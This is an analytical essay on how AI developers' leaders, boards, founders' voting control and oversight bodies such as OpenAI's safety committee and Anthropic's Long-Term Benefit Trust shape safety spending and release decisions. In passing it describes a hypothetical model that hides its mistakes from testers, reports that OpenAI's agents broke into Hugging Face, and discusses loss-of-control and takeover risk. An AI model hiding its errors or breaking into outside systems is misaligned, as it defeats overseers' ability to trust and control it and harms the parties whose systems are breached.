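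A leader who accepts the first part of this argument has less reason to spend on safety at their own company. Suppose the leader believes there is a 10% chance of disaster but thinks rivals account for nine-tenths of it. The company's own precautions can reduce only the remaining tenth, so the leader in the spending model would again choose $3.2 billion, the same as someone who believes the chance is 1% and controls all of the risk. A leader who accepts the second part may even regard a bigger training run as a safety measure, because it keeps the company in a position to influence others.

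People who are just as frightened can reach the opposite conclusion. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now directs the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that he doesn't believe AI can be scaled safely and that the leading companies should stop using their vast computing power to build better models.

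The argument for staying at the frontier can be used to justify any speed, because the careful company has to keep up however fast the least careful one goes. If several companies each believe that they are the careful one, each has a reason to match the others, and all of them end up going faster than any of them wanted. Something like this seems to be happening. Jakub Pachocki gave staying at the frontier as the reason for OpenAI's focus on recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement too, according to Mowshowitz.

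Whether a careful company makes the world safer depends on how much its example reduces the risk from rivals and how much risk it adds through its own models and the extra competition. Nobody has measured either effect. Suppose that its rivals alone would create a 10% chance of disaster, and that the company's example lowers this to 8%. The company then makes the world safer if it adds one percentage point of risk, for a total of 9%, but more dangerous if it adds three, for a total of 11%.

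The evidence that rivals copy good practices is mixed. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks resemble Anthropic's, but Dubach points out that all three companies may have been responding to the same pressure from regulators. By July 2026, all three had weakened or dropped commitments to pause, so if companies copy each other, they may also copy decisions to weaken safety commitments. Dubach suggests comparing how fast capabilities and safety practices spread between companies. In May, Dubach thought capabilities were spreading faster.

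A leader could answer much of the objection by saying in advance how far behind the company is willing to fall and what evidence would show that the strategy had failed. Anthropic's recent training delay suggests that the company doesn't always go as fast as it can, but one delay doesn't set a limit for the future.

### Investors and Anthropic's listing

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares sold for $83 and closed that day at $97.17 (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

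Anthropic's listing came at an awkward time. About two weeks earlier, investors were questioning a proposed $1.5 trillion valuation and waiting for October's revenue figures after growth slowed, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). In *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, Barmann (2026) thought OpenAI's decision to postpone its own listing looked increasingly wise.

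Mills reports that the high valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI put both companies under pressure to keep producing better models. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. This advice is sensible, but if enough shareholders follow it, they could come to see safety work as a reason to sell. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) also warned that some investors could value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

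Anthropic has already accepted some commercial costs. It refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by naming it a "supply-chain risk". In March 2026 a federal judge made a preliminary ruling in Anthropic's favour. A company with weaker sales might have found it much harder to refuse, which somewhat supports the argument for staying at the frontier.

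Anthropic was profitable in the first half of 2026 and had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz. But its $800 billion of computing commitments are roughly six times that amount. It can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep supplying money, so a disappointing year could put it under financial pressure.

Analysts' quarterly forecasts may become a problem sooner. If Caskey and Ozel's findings carry over to AI, the risk to safety spending would be greatest in a quarter when Anthropic was just short of its forecast. Safety research that no customer pays for would be easy to cut, because nobody outside the company would notice for months. The founders' special voting rights give them some protection from impatient shareholders, but a falling share price would still make it harder to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

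There is no good evidence yet that the listing has changed Anthropic's behaviour. Its share price rose when it announced the six-week training delay, but investors may be less relaxed about a delay that lets a competitor take Anthropic's customers.

### Where should the extra computing power come from?

A leader who wants more safety research has to take computing power from something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models this choice for a single developer during the period when AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the developer gives half its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

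In the model, a regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophic loss of control. It can't let customers lose more than 11.5% of the value they would get from the developer's services during those 18 months, or delay any stage of progress by more than a year. The regulator can take chips from customers, which leaves the pace of progress unchanged, or from capability research, which slows it. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also means spending longer at each dangerous level and making customers wait longer for better models.

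| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Take chips from customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Take chips from capability research | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

The better choice depends on what happens to the research chips once the race is over. If they can all go to customers, finishing early is very valuable, so it is better to take chips from customers now than to delay. If customers can't use them, delay matters less, and chips should come from capability research too, as in the last row. Gan puts the dividing line at customers getting 63.5% of the computing power after the race.

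The timing of safety research matters more than who gives up the chips. If the developer puts about 26% of its computing power into safety during the first 30% of progress and then returns to 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 52.1% without any delay. Early safety research helps because what researchers learn reduces the danger at every later stage.

The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and isn't an estimate from data. Starting from 25% instead makes the danger smaller throughout but doesn't change which source of chips is better. That depends much more on what customers would lose. If the value of extra computing power to them falls faster than Gan assumes, capability research becomes the better source even when customers could use every chip it frees.

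Gan's regulator cares only about safety, customers and delay, but a real chief executive must also consider investors and rivals. Taking chips from customers reduces revenue immediately, while taking them from research may leave the company with a weaker model next year. Two equally frightened leaders could therefore make opposite choices, and one who worried about both revenue and rivals might leave safety at 5%.

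Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of which source would be better in practice. When research already has a large share of the chips, taking a few away hardly slows it. Gan calculates that once the research share is above about 64%, extra chips for safety should come from research, even if customers could use all the chips that slowing research would free. In the first half of 2026, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's spending on computing power. The remaining 73% or more would favour slowing capability research if it all went to research, but it also covered free users and the company's own use of its models. If those took more than about nine percentage points, the research share could be below 64%, and the answer would depend on how many of the freed chips customers could use.

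## What changes when a founder controls the company?

A hired chief executive could lose the job for moving computing power from paying customers to safety research, but a founder with most of the votes could make the same move and stay in charge. The founder could also cancel the safety research, and nobody at the company would have the power to stop it.

### How founders keep control

Most companies give every share one vote, so founders lose their majority once outsiders own more than half of the shares. Many founders avoid this by keeping a class of shares with extra votes, often ten each. If a founder owns 15 million shares with ten votes each and investors own 85 million with one vote each, the founder has 64% of the votes (150 million of 235 million) with 15% of the shares.

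If a founder owns a fraction *f* of the company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has ordinary shares, the founder's share of the votes is:

*10f ÷ (10f + 1 − f)*

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the founder needs just over 1/11 of the shares, or about 9.1%, for a majority of the votes. Ten-vote shares usually turn into ordinary one-vote shares when their owner sells them. If a founder with 15 million of a company's 100 million shares sold six million, the remaining nine million would carry 90 million votes against the investors' 91 million, and the founder would lose control.

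Share structures with more than one class are becoming more common. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the US had one, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Votes matter mainly because shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. A founder with a majority of the votes can replace directors who want a new chief executive, or avoid electing them in the first place. Founders who also chair the board have a lot of influence over what it discusses.

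Some founders have power without voting control because staff and investors don't want to stay without them. Sam Altman had no controlling block of shares in OpenAI, but when the board dismissed him in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

### Are founders more overconfident?

*Are Founder CEOs More Overconfident Than Professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) compared founders with hired chief executives at S&P 1500 companies. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in earnings calls. They were also more likely to issue profit forecasts that proved too high, and the way they held on to share options suggested they thought their companies' shares were undervalued.

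The profit forecasts are the strongest evidence here because actual profits showed which forecasts were wrong, whereas optimistic tweets could just be salesmanship. One likely explanation is that people who expect to fail rarely start companies. Founders of large listed companies have also had years of success to convince them that their doubters were wrong.

Lee and colleagues measured confidence about business, not about danger. An AI founder could accept that the technology might kill everyone and still overrate the company's ability to prevent it. That overconfidence would not show up in the founder's estimate of the overall danger, and nobody has measured it at AI developers.

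Founder-led companies also invest more. In *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (2009), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found that founders ran 11% of the largest listed US companies, and that these companies spent more on research and development and on buildings and equipment than companies run by later chief executives. Equal investments in the founder-led companies from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten the benchmark by 8.3% a year, or by 4.4% a year after he adjusted for differences between the companies, their industries and their chief executives.

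A founder with this willingness to invest might pay for safety research that takes years to produce results. But most research and development at an AI developer makes models more capable, so the same willingness could also speed up the AI race.

### Powerful leaders and extreme results

In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira studied what happens when one person makes a company's decisions. They reasoned that a chief executive who needs other people's agreement has to compromise, which tends to remove both the worst decisions and the best ones. If so, companies with powerful leaders should have more extreme results, even if their average results are no different.

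In a study of large US companies between 1992 and 1999, a chief executive counted as more powerful if that person had founded the company, was the only manager on the board, or also held the titles of chair and president. Share returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives, which were among both the best and the worst performers. Some of this difference may arise because young, risky businesses are more likely to still have their founders, and statistical controls may not remove all of that effect.

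Adams and colleagues studied financial results. The closest evidence on safety comes from Magnan and colleagues, who found that chief executives who had lived through childhood disasters reduced injuries most when they had more power over their boards. It seems reasonable to infer that control magnifies the effect of a leader's beliefs about risk. A cautious founder with control could keep a safety budget that investors wanted to cut, but a reckless one could neglect safety without anyone being able to stop it.

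These two effects don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a cautious founder wants to spend $7 billion on safety and a reckless one wants to spend $1 billion. Weak control moves the final budget a fifth of the way from the board's preferred amount to the founder's, while strong control moves it nine-tenths of the way. As in most rows of the earlier spending example, the chance of disaster is 10% with no safety spending, and each $1 billion removes about 39% of the remaining risk.

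| What the board wants to spend | Founder's control | Risk under cautious founder | Risk under reckless founder | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | Weak | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| $4 billion | Strong | 0.4% | 5.2% | 2.8% |
| $1 billion | Weak | 3.3% | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| $1 billion | Strong | 0.4% | 6.1% | 3.2% |

If the board wants to spend $4 billion on safety, average spending is the same under weak and strong founder control, but strong control doubles the average risk. The first few billion dollars reduce risk the most, so the reckless founder's cuts add more risk than the cautious founder's extra spending removes. If the board wants to spend only $1 billion, strong control lowers the average risk, because the board would not restrain the reckless founder and would limit the cautious founder's spending.

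Whether founder control makes AI safer on average therefore depends a lot on what boards and shareholders would choose without it.

### Who could remove the leader?

The five developers give their leaders very different amounts of protection. The table shows the position in late 2026.

| Developer | Leader | Who has most of the shareholder votes | Who chooses the directors | Who could remove the leader |
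|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, about 61% | Zuckerberg | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace it |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk | Musk, about 85% before the June listing | Musk | Only Musk |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, about 52% together | Page and Brin, if they agree | Sundar Pichai, whom Alphabet's board can replace |
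| OpenAI | Sam Altman | No single shareholder | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The board |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Seven co-founders, 50.1% through one share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four seats, the co-founders for three | The board |

Zuckerberg's position is close to the worked example. He had 3.42 billion votes at Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, according to the newsletter post *Meta AGM Results*. The share counts Meta filed after the meeting imply a total of about 5.62 billion votes, so he had 61% of the votes with only about 13% of the shares.

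Musk has much more protection. Before SpaceX listed, he held 85.1% of the votes, through 12.3% of its ordinary shares and 93.6% of the shares that carry ten votes each (investingLive, 2026, citing the company's filing). The shares SpaceX sold in June will have reduced his voting power only slightly.

The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* notes that boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss founders, even those who control the votes. At SpaceX, however, only the holders of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. In a letter reported by Fortune (2026), a group of investment fund overseers complained that he can be fired only if he votes against himself. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the ten-vote shares also elect a majority of the board on their own. Musk could therefore sell all his ordinary shares and still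 keep both positions and control of the board.

Alphabet's founders, Page and Brin, no longer run the company. Together they control 52% of the votes while owning less than 11% of the company, according to a shareholder resolution in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Neither has a majority alone. Both sit on the board, but Pichai manages Google and can replace Kavukcuoglu as he would any other senior manager. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind but has no comparable block of votes in Alphabet.

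No founder controls OpenAI. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, its non-profit foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. Altman could still be hard to replace because employees might threaten to leave, as most did when the board fired him in 2023.

Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated. Its October 2026 registration statement describes a single Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues, but no right to profits.

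Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic has roughly 18 billion shares, so the seven together own about 9% of it. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with less than 2% of the company but still a majority of the votes. They would also lose less money in a disaster, so the public would depend more on their consciences.

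Amodei can't vote the special share alone. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. Amodei therefore needs at least three of the other six co-founders to be sure of winning, which makes him much weaker than Musk or Zuckerberg. But the seven may not disagree often, since they left OpenAI around the same time to build a company with a particular view of AI risk, and one of them, Daniela Amodei, is his sister and chairs the board.

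The trust, rather than the co-founders, elects four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs an additional approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Directors elected by the trust could in principle outvote the directors the founders choose and dismiss Amodei. However, Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees side with them.

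The companies' safety ratings look a little like the pattern Adams and colleagues found. Anthropic, Meta and xAI are the three developers where founders run the business and have most of the votes. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic scored highest of the five companies, and Meta and xAI scored lowest. This is weak evidence, because three companies picked at random from the five would include both the best and the worst three times in ten, and because Anthropic's founders had no special share until November.

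### Would ordinary shareholders be more careful?

The main argument for founder control at a dangerous company is that it lets a leader accept lower profits for the sake of safety. Caskey and Ozel found that injuries rise when companies just meet profit forecasts, which suggests why this could matter. A founder whom shareholders can't dismiss has less reason to cut safety work to avoid a bad quarter. According to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), Anthropic's founders published a letter with the prospectus reserving the right to move more slowly to make their systems safer, even if this makes the company less competitive. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote them on this.

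Founder control doesn't seem to have been bad for investors. According to Ritter's figures, technology companies that listed with unequal voting rights since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal voting rights trailed by 2.4. Founders of promising companies can probably demand more voting power, which would explain some of the gap. Share returns also leave out most of the harm a company does to other people.

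Shareholders with more power would not necessarily use it to make AI safer. At Meta's May meeting, a proposal to give every share an equal vote got 26.5% of the votes. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least 78% of the other votes were in favour. A proposal for more oversight of how Meta uses data for AI got only 10.2%, probably about a third of the other votes by the same calculation. Most outside shareholders wanted more say, but apparently not so they could supervise Meta's AI more closely. However, they may have thought the oversight proposal was badly designed, and it concerned data use rather than catastrophic risk.

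Companies that finance or supply a developer can still constrain a founder who controls the votes. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, in shares with no vote on general matters. But Zinner points out that suppliers have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Nearly all of Anthropic's commitments are for computing power and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of the total falls due within a year. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these contracts to pressure Anthropic, but a founder who wanted to slow down for a year would still have to pay for the chips.

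The argument against founder control is that a founder who is wrong about the danger can stay in charge without changing their mind. Musk's companies may have excellent safety staff, but if he dismisses their concerns, no board can replace him with someone who would listen. The same applies if a cautious founder becomes less cautious, as Amodei could if he changed his mind about slowing down.

Control can also pass to people whose views nobody outside the company knows. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic's founders can name ranked successors in confidence. The special share expires only after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining. Expiry dates are a common compromise, but they may be too slow for AI. The shareholder resolution at Alphabet suggested phasing out unequal votes within seven years,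 and seven years ago the most capable language model could barely write a coherent page.

The power to dismiss a leader offers only limited protection, though. The boards of BP, Massey and Boeing could all have replaced their chief executives, but they left them in place until after people had died. Boeing dismissed Dennis Muilenburg nine months after the second 737 MAX crash. Dismissing a leader after an accident may help to prevent the next one, but it would be no use if the first were a catastrophe.

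A company could try to get the benefit of founder control without most of the danger by letting the founder slow development but not speed it up. In the example where the board wants to spend $4 billion, if a founder with strong control could raise the safety budget but never push it below the board's figure, the average risk would be about 0.9%, lower than in any row of the table. Such a rule would be difficult to write, because a founder could describe a larger training run as necessary for safety research. A founder who chooses the directors could also choose ones who want to spend very little on safety. None of the five developers' voting arrangements separates the two powers, so whoever can overrule investors to delay a model can also overrule them to release it.

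## Can boards and trusts restrain an overconfident leader?

The boards of BP, Massey and Boeing had the legal power to dismiss their chief executives, but that was not enough. A board that wants to restrain a leader on risk also needs information from sources other than that leader, enough expertise to understand it, and a way to use its power without wrecking the company.

Suppose an AI developer's testers find that a new model hides its mistakes, and the chief executive wants to launch it anyway. Directors who hear only the chief executive's summary won't know about the problem. If they see the full results but can't judge how serious the problem is, they will probably accept the chief executive's opinion. If they understand the danger but can only give advice, the launch can go ahead. And if their only power is to fire the chief executive, they may decide not to use it when most of the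 staff would quit in response.

The table gives rough judgements of how four bodies measure up.

| Body | Independent information | Expertise in the danger | Legal power | Could it survive using its power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's board, 2018 | Little | Little | Full | Yes |
| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | Some, from senior staff | Some | Full | No |
| OpenAI's safety committee, 2026 | Unclear | Strong | Can hold back a model | Probably |
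| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2026 | Some advance notice | Little on AI | Elects and removes most directors | Untested |

### What happened when the law strengthened boards

Boards often choose overconfident leaders. *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* presents a mathematical model in which a board that cares only about the company's value is more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a realistic one. In the model, some overconfidence raises the company's value because it offsets a chief executive's natural caution, but overconfident chief executives also spend too little on gathering information. A board that relies on its chief executive for information may therefore learn least when that person is overconfident, which is when it most needs to be informed.

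The best evidence that boards can restrain overconfident leaders comes from a change in US law. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron collapsed. The act and new stock exchange rules required listed companies to have a fully independent audit committee and a majority of independent directors, meaning people without significant ties to management. Some companies already met these requirements, which let Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015) use the reforms as a natural experiment in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*.

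They scored chief executives' confidence by their share options, as in the later study of workplace accidents, and asked whether confident leaders behaved differently once their boards had changed. The working version, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (2014), drew on about 22,000 company-years between 1992 and 2012. Its main equation was roughly:

*capital spending = a × confidence + b × confidence (from 2002 only) + the general level that year + the effect of the industry, company and chief executive*

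With spending measured as a percentage of the company's assets, *a* was 1.88 and *b* was −1.40. Before the reforms, a chief executive who scored 0.75 for confidence would have spent about $94 million a year more on buildings and equipment than one who scored 0.25, if each ran a company with $10 billion of assets. After the reforms, the gap would have been about $24 million, because the effect of confidence fell by 74%. When Banerjee and colleagues compared each company with its own record instead, the effect fell by 63%.

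Companies with overconfident leaders also became less risky, paid higher dividends, made better acquisitions and performed better. None of this happened at companies that already had independent boards. This is the study's most persuasive result, because the Act's other requirements, such as having chief executives certify the accounts, applied to those companies too. If certification had caused the changes, those companies should have changed as well.

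The timing of the reforms is a weakness in this evidence. The working version counts everything from 2002 onwards as "after" the reforms, although the stock exchanges didn't finalise their rules on independent directors until late 2003. The technology bubble had also just burst, which may have chastened confident executives whatever their boards did. Companies that already had independent boards provide a comparison, but they may have differed in ways that made them less exposed to the crash.

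A bigger problem is that the study measured investment and share values rather than safety. Banerjee's later study of accidents found that overconfident leaders' spending on new equipment seemed to make workers safer, so a board that curbed this spending could have made shareholders richer but accidents more likely.

Pryshchepa's *Disciplining entrenched managers through corporate governance reform* found that after the reforms strengthened boards, companies whose managers were hard to dismiss made more risky investments, which increased the companies' value. Independent directors apparently pushed both reckless and timid managers towards whatever suited shareholders. At an AI developer, such a board might restrain a leader whose plans would lose money, but it might also press a cautious leader to release models sooner.

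### What the Boeing case requires of directors

Shareholders can also sue directors who fail to monitor risks. In Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, directors can be personally liable if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting the company's most important risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. These cases are hard to win, and Mondaq (2021) quotes a description of the argument as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" for a plaintiff. But in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a claim against the directors of an ice-cream maker after a deadly outbreak of listeria. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* attributes the decision to food safety being "mission critical" to the company.

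Aircraft safety is just as central to Boeing. After the two 737 MAX crashes, shareholders accused the directors of both kinds of failure. According to the D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), they alleged that the directors had set up no way of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the first and the second. In September 2021 a judge let the case proceed. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* reports that the judge thought a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, but dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers.

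Gaps in Boeing's records counted against its directors. The judge reasoned that if the records Boeing handed over contained nothing to clear the directors, it was fair to infer that no such evidence existed, according to Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021). A director who had asked searching questions about safety would have had trouble proving it if the minutes didn't record them.

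The directors settled for $237.5 million (JD Supra, *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*), about 1% of the $22.5 billion that the crashes had cost Boeing by 2020 (Quimbee, *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). Insurers paid the settlement, not the directors personally. The case settled before trial, and the judge had decided only that the shareholders' allegations, if true, were serious enough for it to continue. It is therefore a better guide to what the law requires of boards than to what Boeing's directors did.

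Directors' legal duty of oversight is fairly modest. They must have a regular way of hearing about the gravest dangers and must respond to warnings, but they don't have to make the right decision. If an AI developer's board read the test results every month, debated them in good faith and then approved a launch that ended in disaster, its members would probably not be liable.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and a court would very likely find that model safety is mission critical to them. But no court has yet ruled on this, and LexPlug's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* states the board's duty in terms of complying with regulations, and far fewer regulations apply to AI developers than to aircraft makers. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf to recover its losses, so harm to everyone else counts only as far as it costs the company money.

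### Why OpenAI's board could not make the dismissal stick

OpenAI's board was supposed to be stronger than Boeing's. It belonged to a non-profit whose purpose was to benefit humanity, and it had no duty to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

The four directors had some information that didn't come from Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, had compiled memos about him. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by several employees, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, as a record of alleged deceptions. Some directors took them as proof that Altman could not be trusted with a technology this important. But the board did not routinely get good information. Helen Toner, another of the four, later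 said the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman, but the board could not enforce its decision because almost everyone it needed had somewhere else to go. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and heard about the dismissal only minutes beforehand, offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him. Staff could therefore threaten to leave without giving up their work. The dismissal also endangered a sale in which many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Even Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the staff letter calling on the board to resign. When Altman returned, only one of the four kept a seat.

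The board weakened its position by refusing to explain itself in detail. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them had never met. More openness might have kept some employees on the board's side, though perhaps not many, because a share sale was pending.

There is little evidence that OpenAI's board was trying to stop a reckless leader. A law firm that reviewed the events for the company's new board concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust and that the directors had not acted over product safety or the pace of development, though OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The episode does show that a board with complete legal power over a chief executive can lose that power within a week.

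### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, and Microsoft got 27% (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Gioino says the Foundation gave up 74% of its control. That seems too strong, because the Foundation still chooses all the company's directors.

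The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI may matter more as a conflict of interest. OpenAI valued the stake at about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and the Foundation's charitable work depends on it. If holding back a model reduced the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would have $6.5 billion less to give away, so its directors could sincerely believe that launching the model would do more good than holding it back.

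Gioino also reported that OpenAI's latest tax filing had dropped the word "safely" from its mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, thinks this will make it harder to hold either board accountable for safety. OpenAI says the new wording serves the same goal. The wording probably matters less than the commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had reviewed the restructuring for a year. Under these commitments, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop a model's release, even if OpenAI's own safety framework would allow the release.

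The power to delay a model is a big improvement on 2023, when the directors' main way to restrain a chief executive was dismissal. Hundreds of employees might resign over the loss of a popular chief executive, but they are much less likely to do so over a six-week delay. A committee can also judge each model separately, delaying one in March and approving another in April, whereas a board can't use dismissal as a regular check.

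Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback. He also founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and has evaluated models for the US government. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Few people are better qualified to tell a chief executive that a test result is alarming, and the Foundation presented him as willing to challenge prevailing assumptions.

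Christiano has less formal power at the company, where he can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings but can't vote. Bret Taylor chairs both the company's board and the Foundation's, so the people supposed to supervise the company partly overlap with those who run it. The committee also depends on OpenAI's staff for test results, and it is unclear whether it can commission its own tests. In 2025 Kolter told a reporter that the committee could ask for delays, but would not say whether it ever had.

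### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Christiano was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He left in 2024 to join the government. Anthropic set up the Trust because it thought being a public benefit corporation was too weak a safeguard. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that this legal form doesn't make directors accountable to the public. Delaware law leaves enforcement to shareholders.

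The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They can elect and remove four directors, as Anthropic confirmed in its registration statement. They also advise the company's leaders on major decisions. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that the company had to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust can block important decisions, but under terms Anthropic had not disclosed.

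The Trust has been slow to use even its undisputed power. One of its four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. In a tie, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have had the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust went about five months without the board majority that is its main source of influence. During that time, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

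People have worried for years about how others can override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written well before the listing, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked, and that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. The company's certificate of incorporation gave them no way to do so without the Trust's consent, so loops concluded that any rule allowing it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

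Since the listing, it matters more whether the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, as Mowshowitz believes. Employees other than the founders now have a class of shares that votes only on limited matters. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has written into its rules a power similar to the one OpenAI's employees used in 2023. Anthropic's employees may be more worried about safety than most and could side with the trustees, but they also hold a lot of stock and chose to work for the founders.

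The trustees have impressive expertise, but mostly outside AI safety. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other three trustees in October as Neil Buddy Shah, head of a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, former head of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body, not an AI safety body. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Running a drug company is decent preparation for deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell, but neither member could check a claim about a model's hidden goals without help.

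The Trust is also not entirely separate from management. Trustees choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the Trust in January 2026 and left in August to become an Anthropic executive. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his judgement as a trustee, but a regulator who left after seven months to join a company they had supervised would attract some suspicion. KSL also reported that because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having a fully independent nominating committee, and that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

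In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, Anthropic assesses its own progress towards five goals, starting with solving the technical problems of AI safety. The main text ends with the Trust's commentary on the company. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". A regular public commentary lets trustees criticise the company without removing anyone. But this one takes up about two pages, after 12 pages of Anthropic's self-assessment. Trustees who wanted to warn the public would do better to publish separately, with their own evidence.

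### Deference and deterrence

One objection to all of these bodies is that they defer to management. Their members are part-time, get most of their information from the company, and usually joined because they admired it. Anthropic's policy required its board to consult the Trust about changes such as February's weakening of the promise to pause, but there is no public record of the trustees opposing that change. They may have agreed with it, but outsiders can't tell whether trustees agree with management or are giving way to it.

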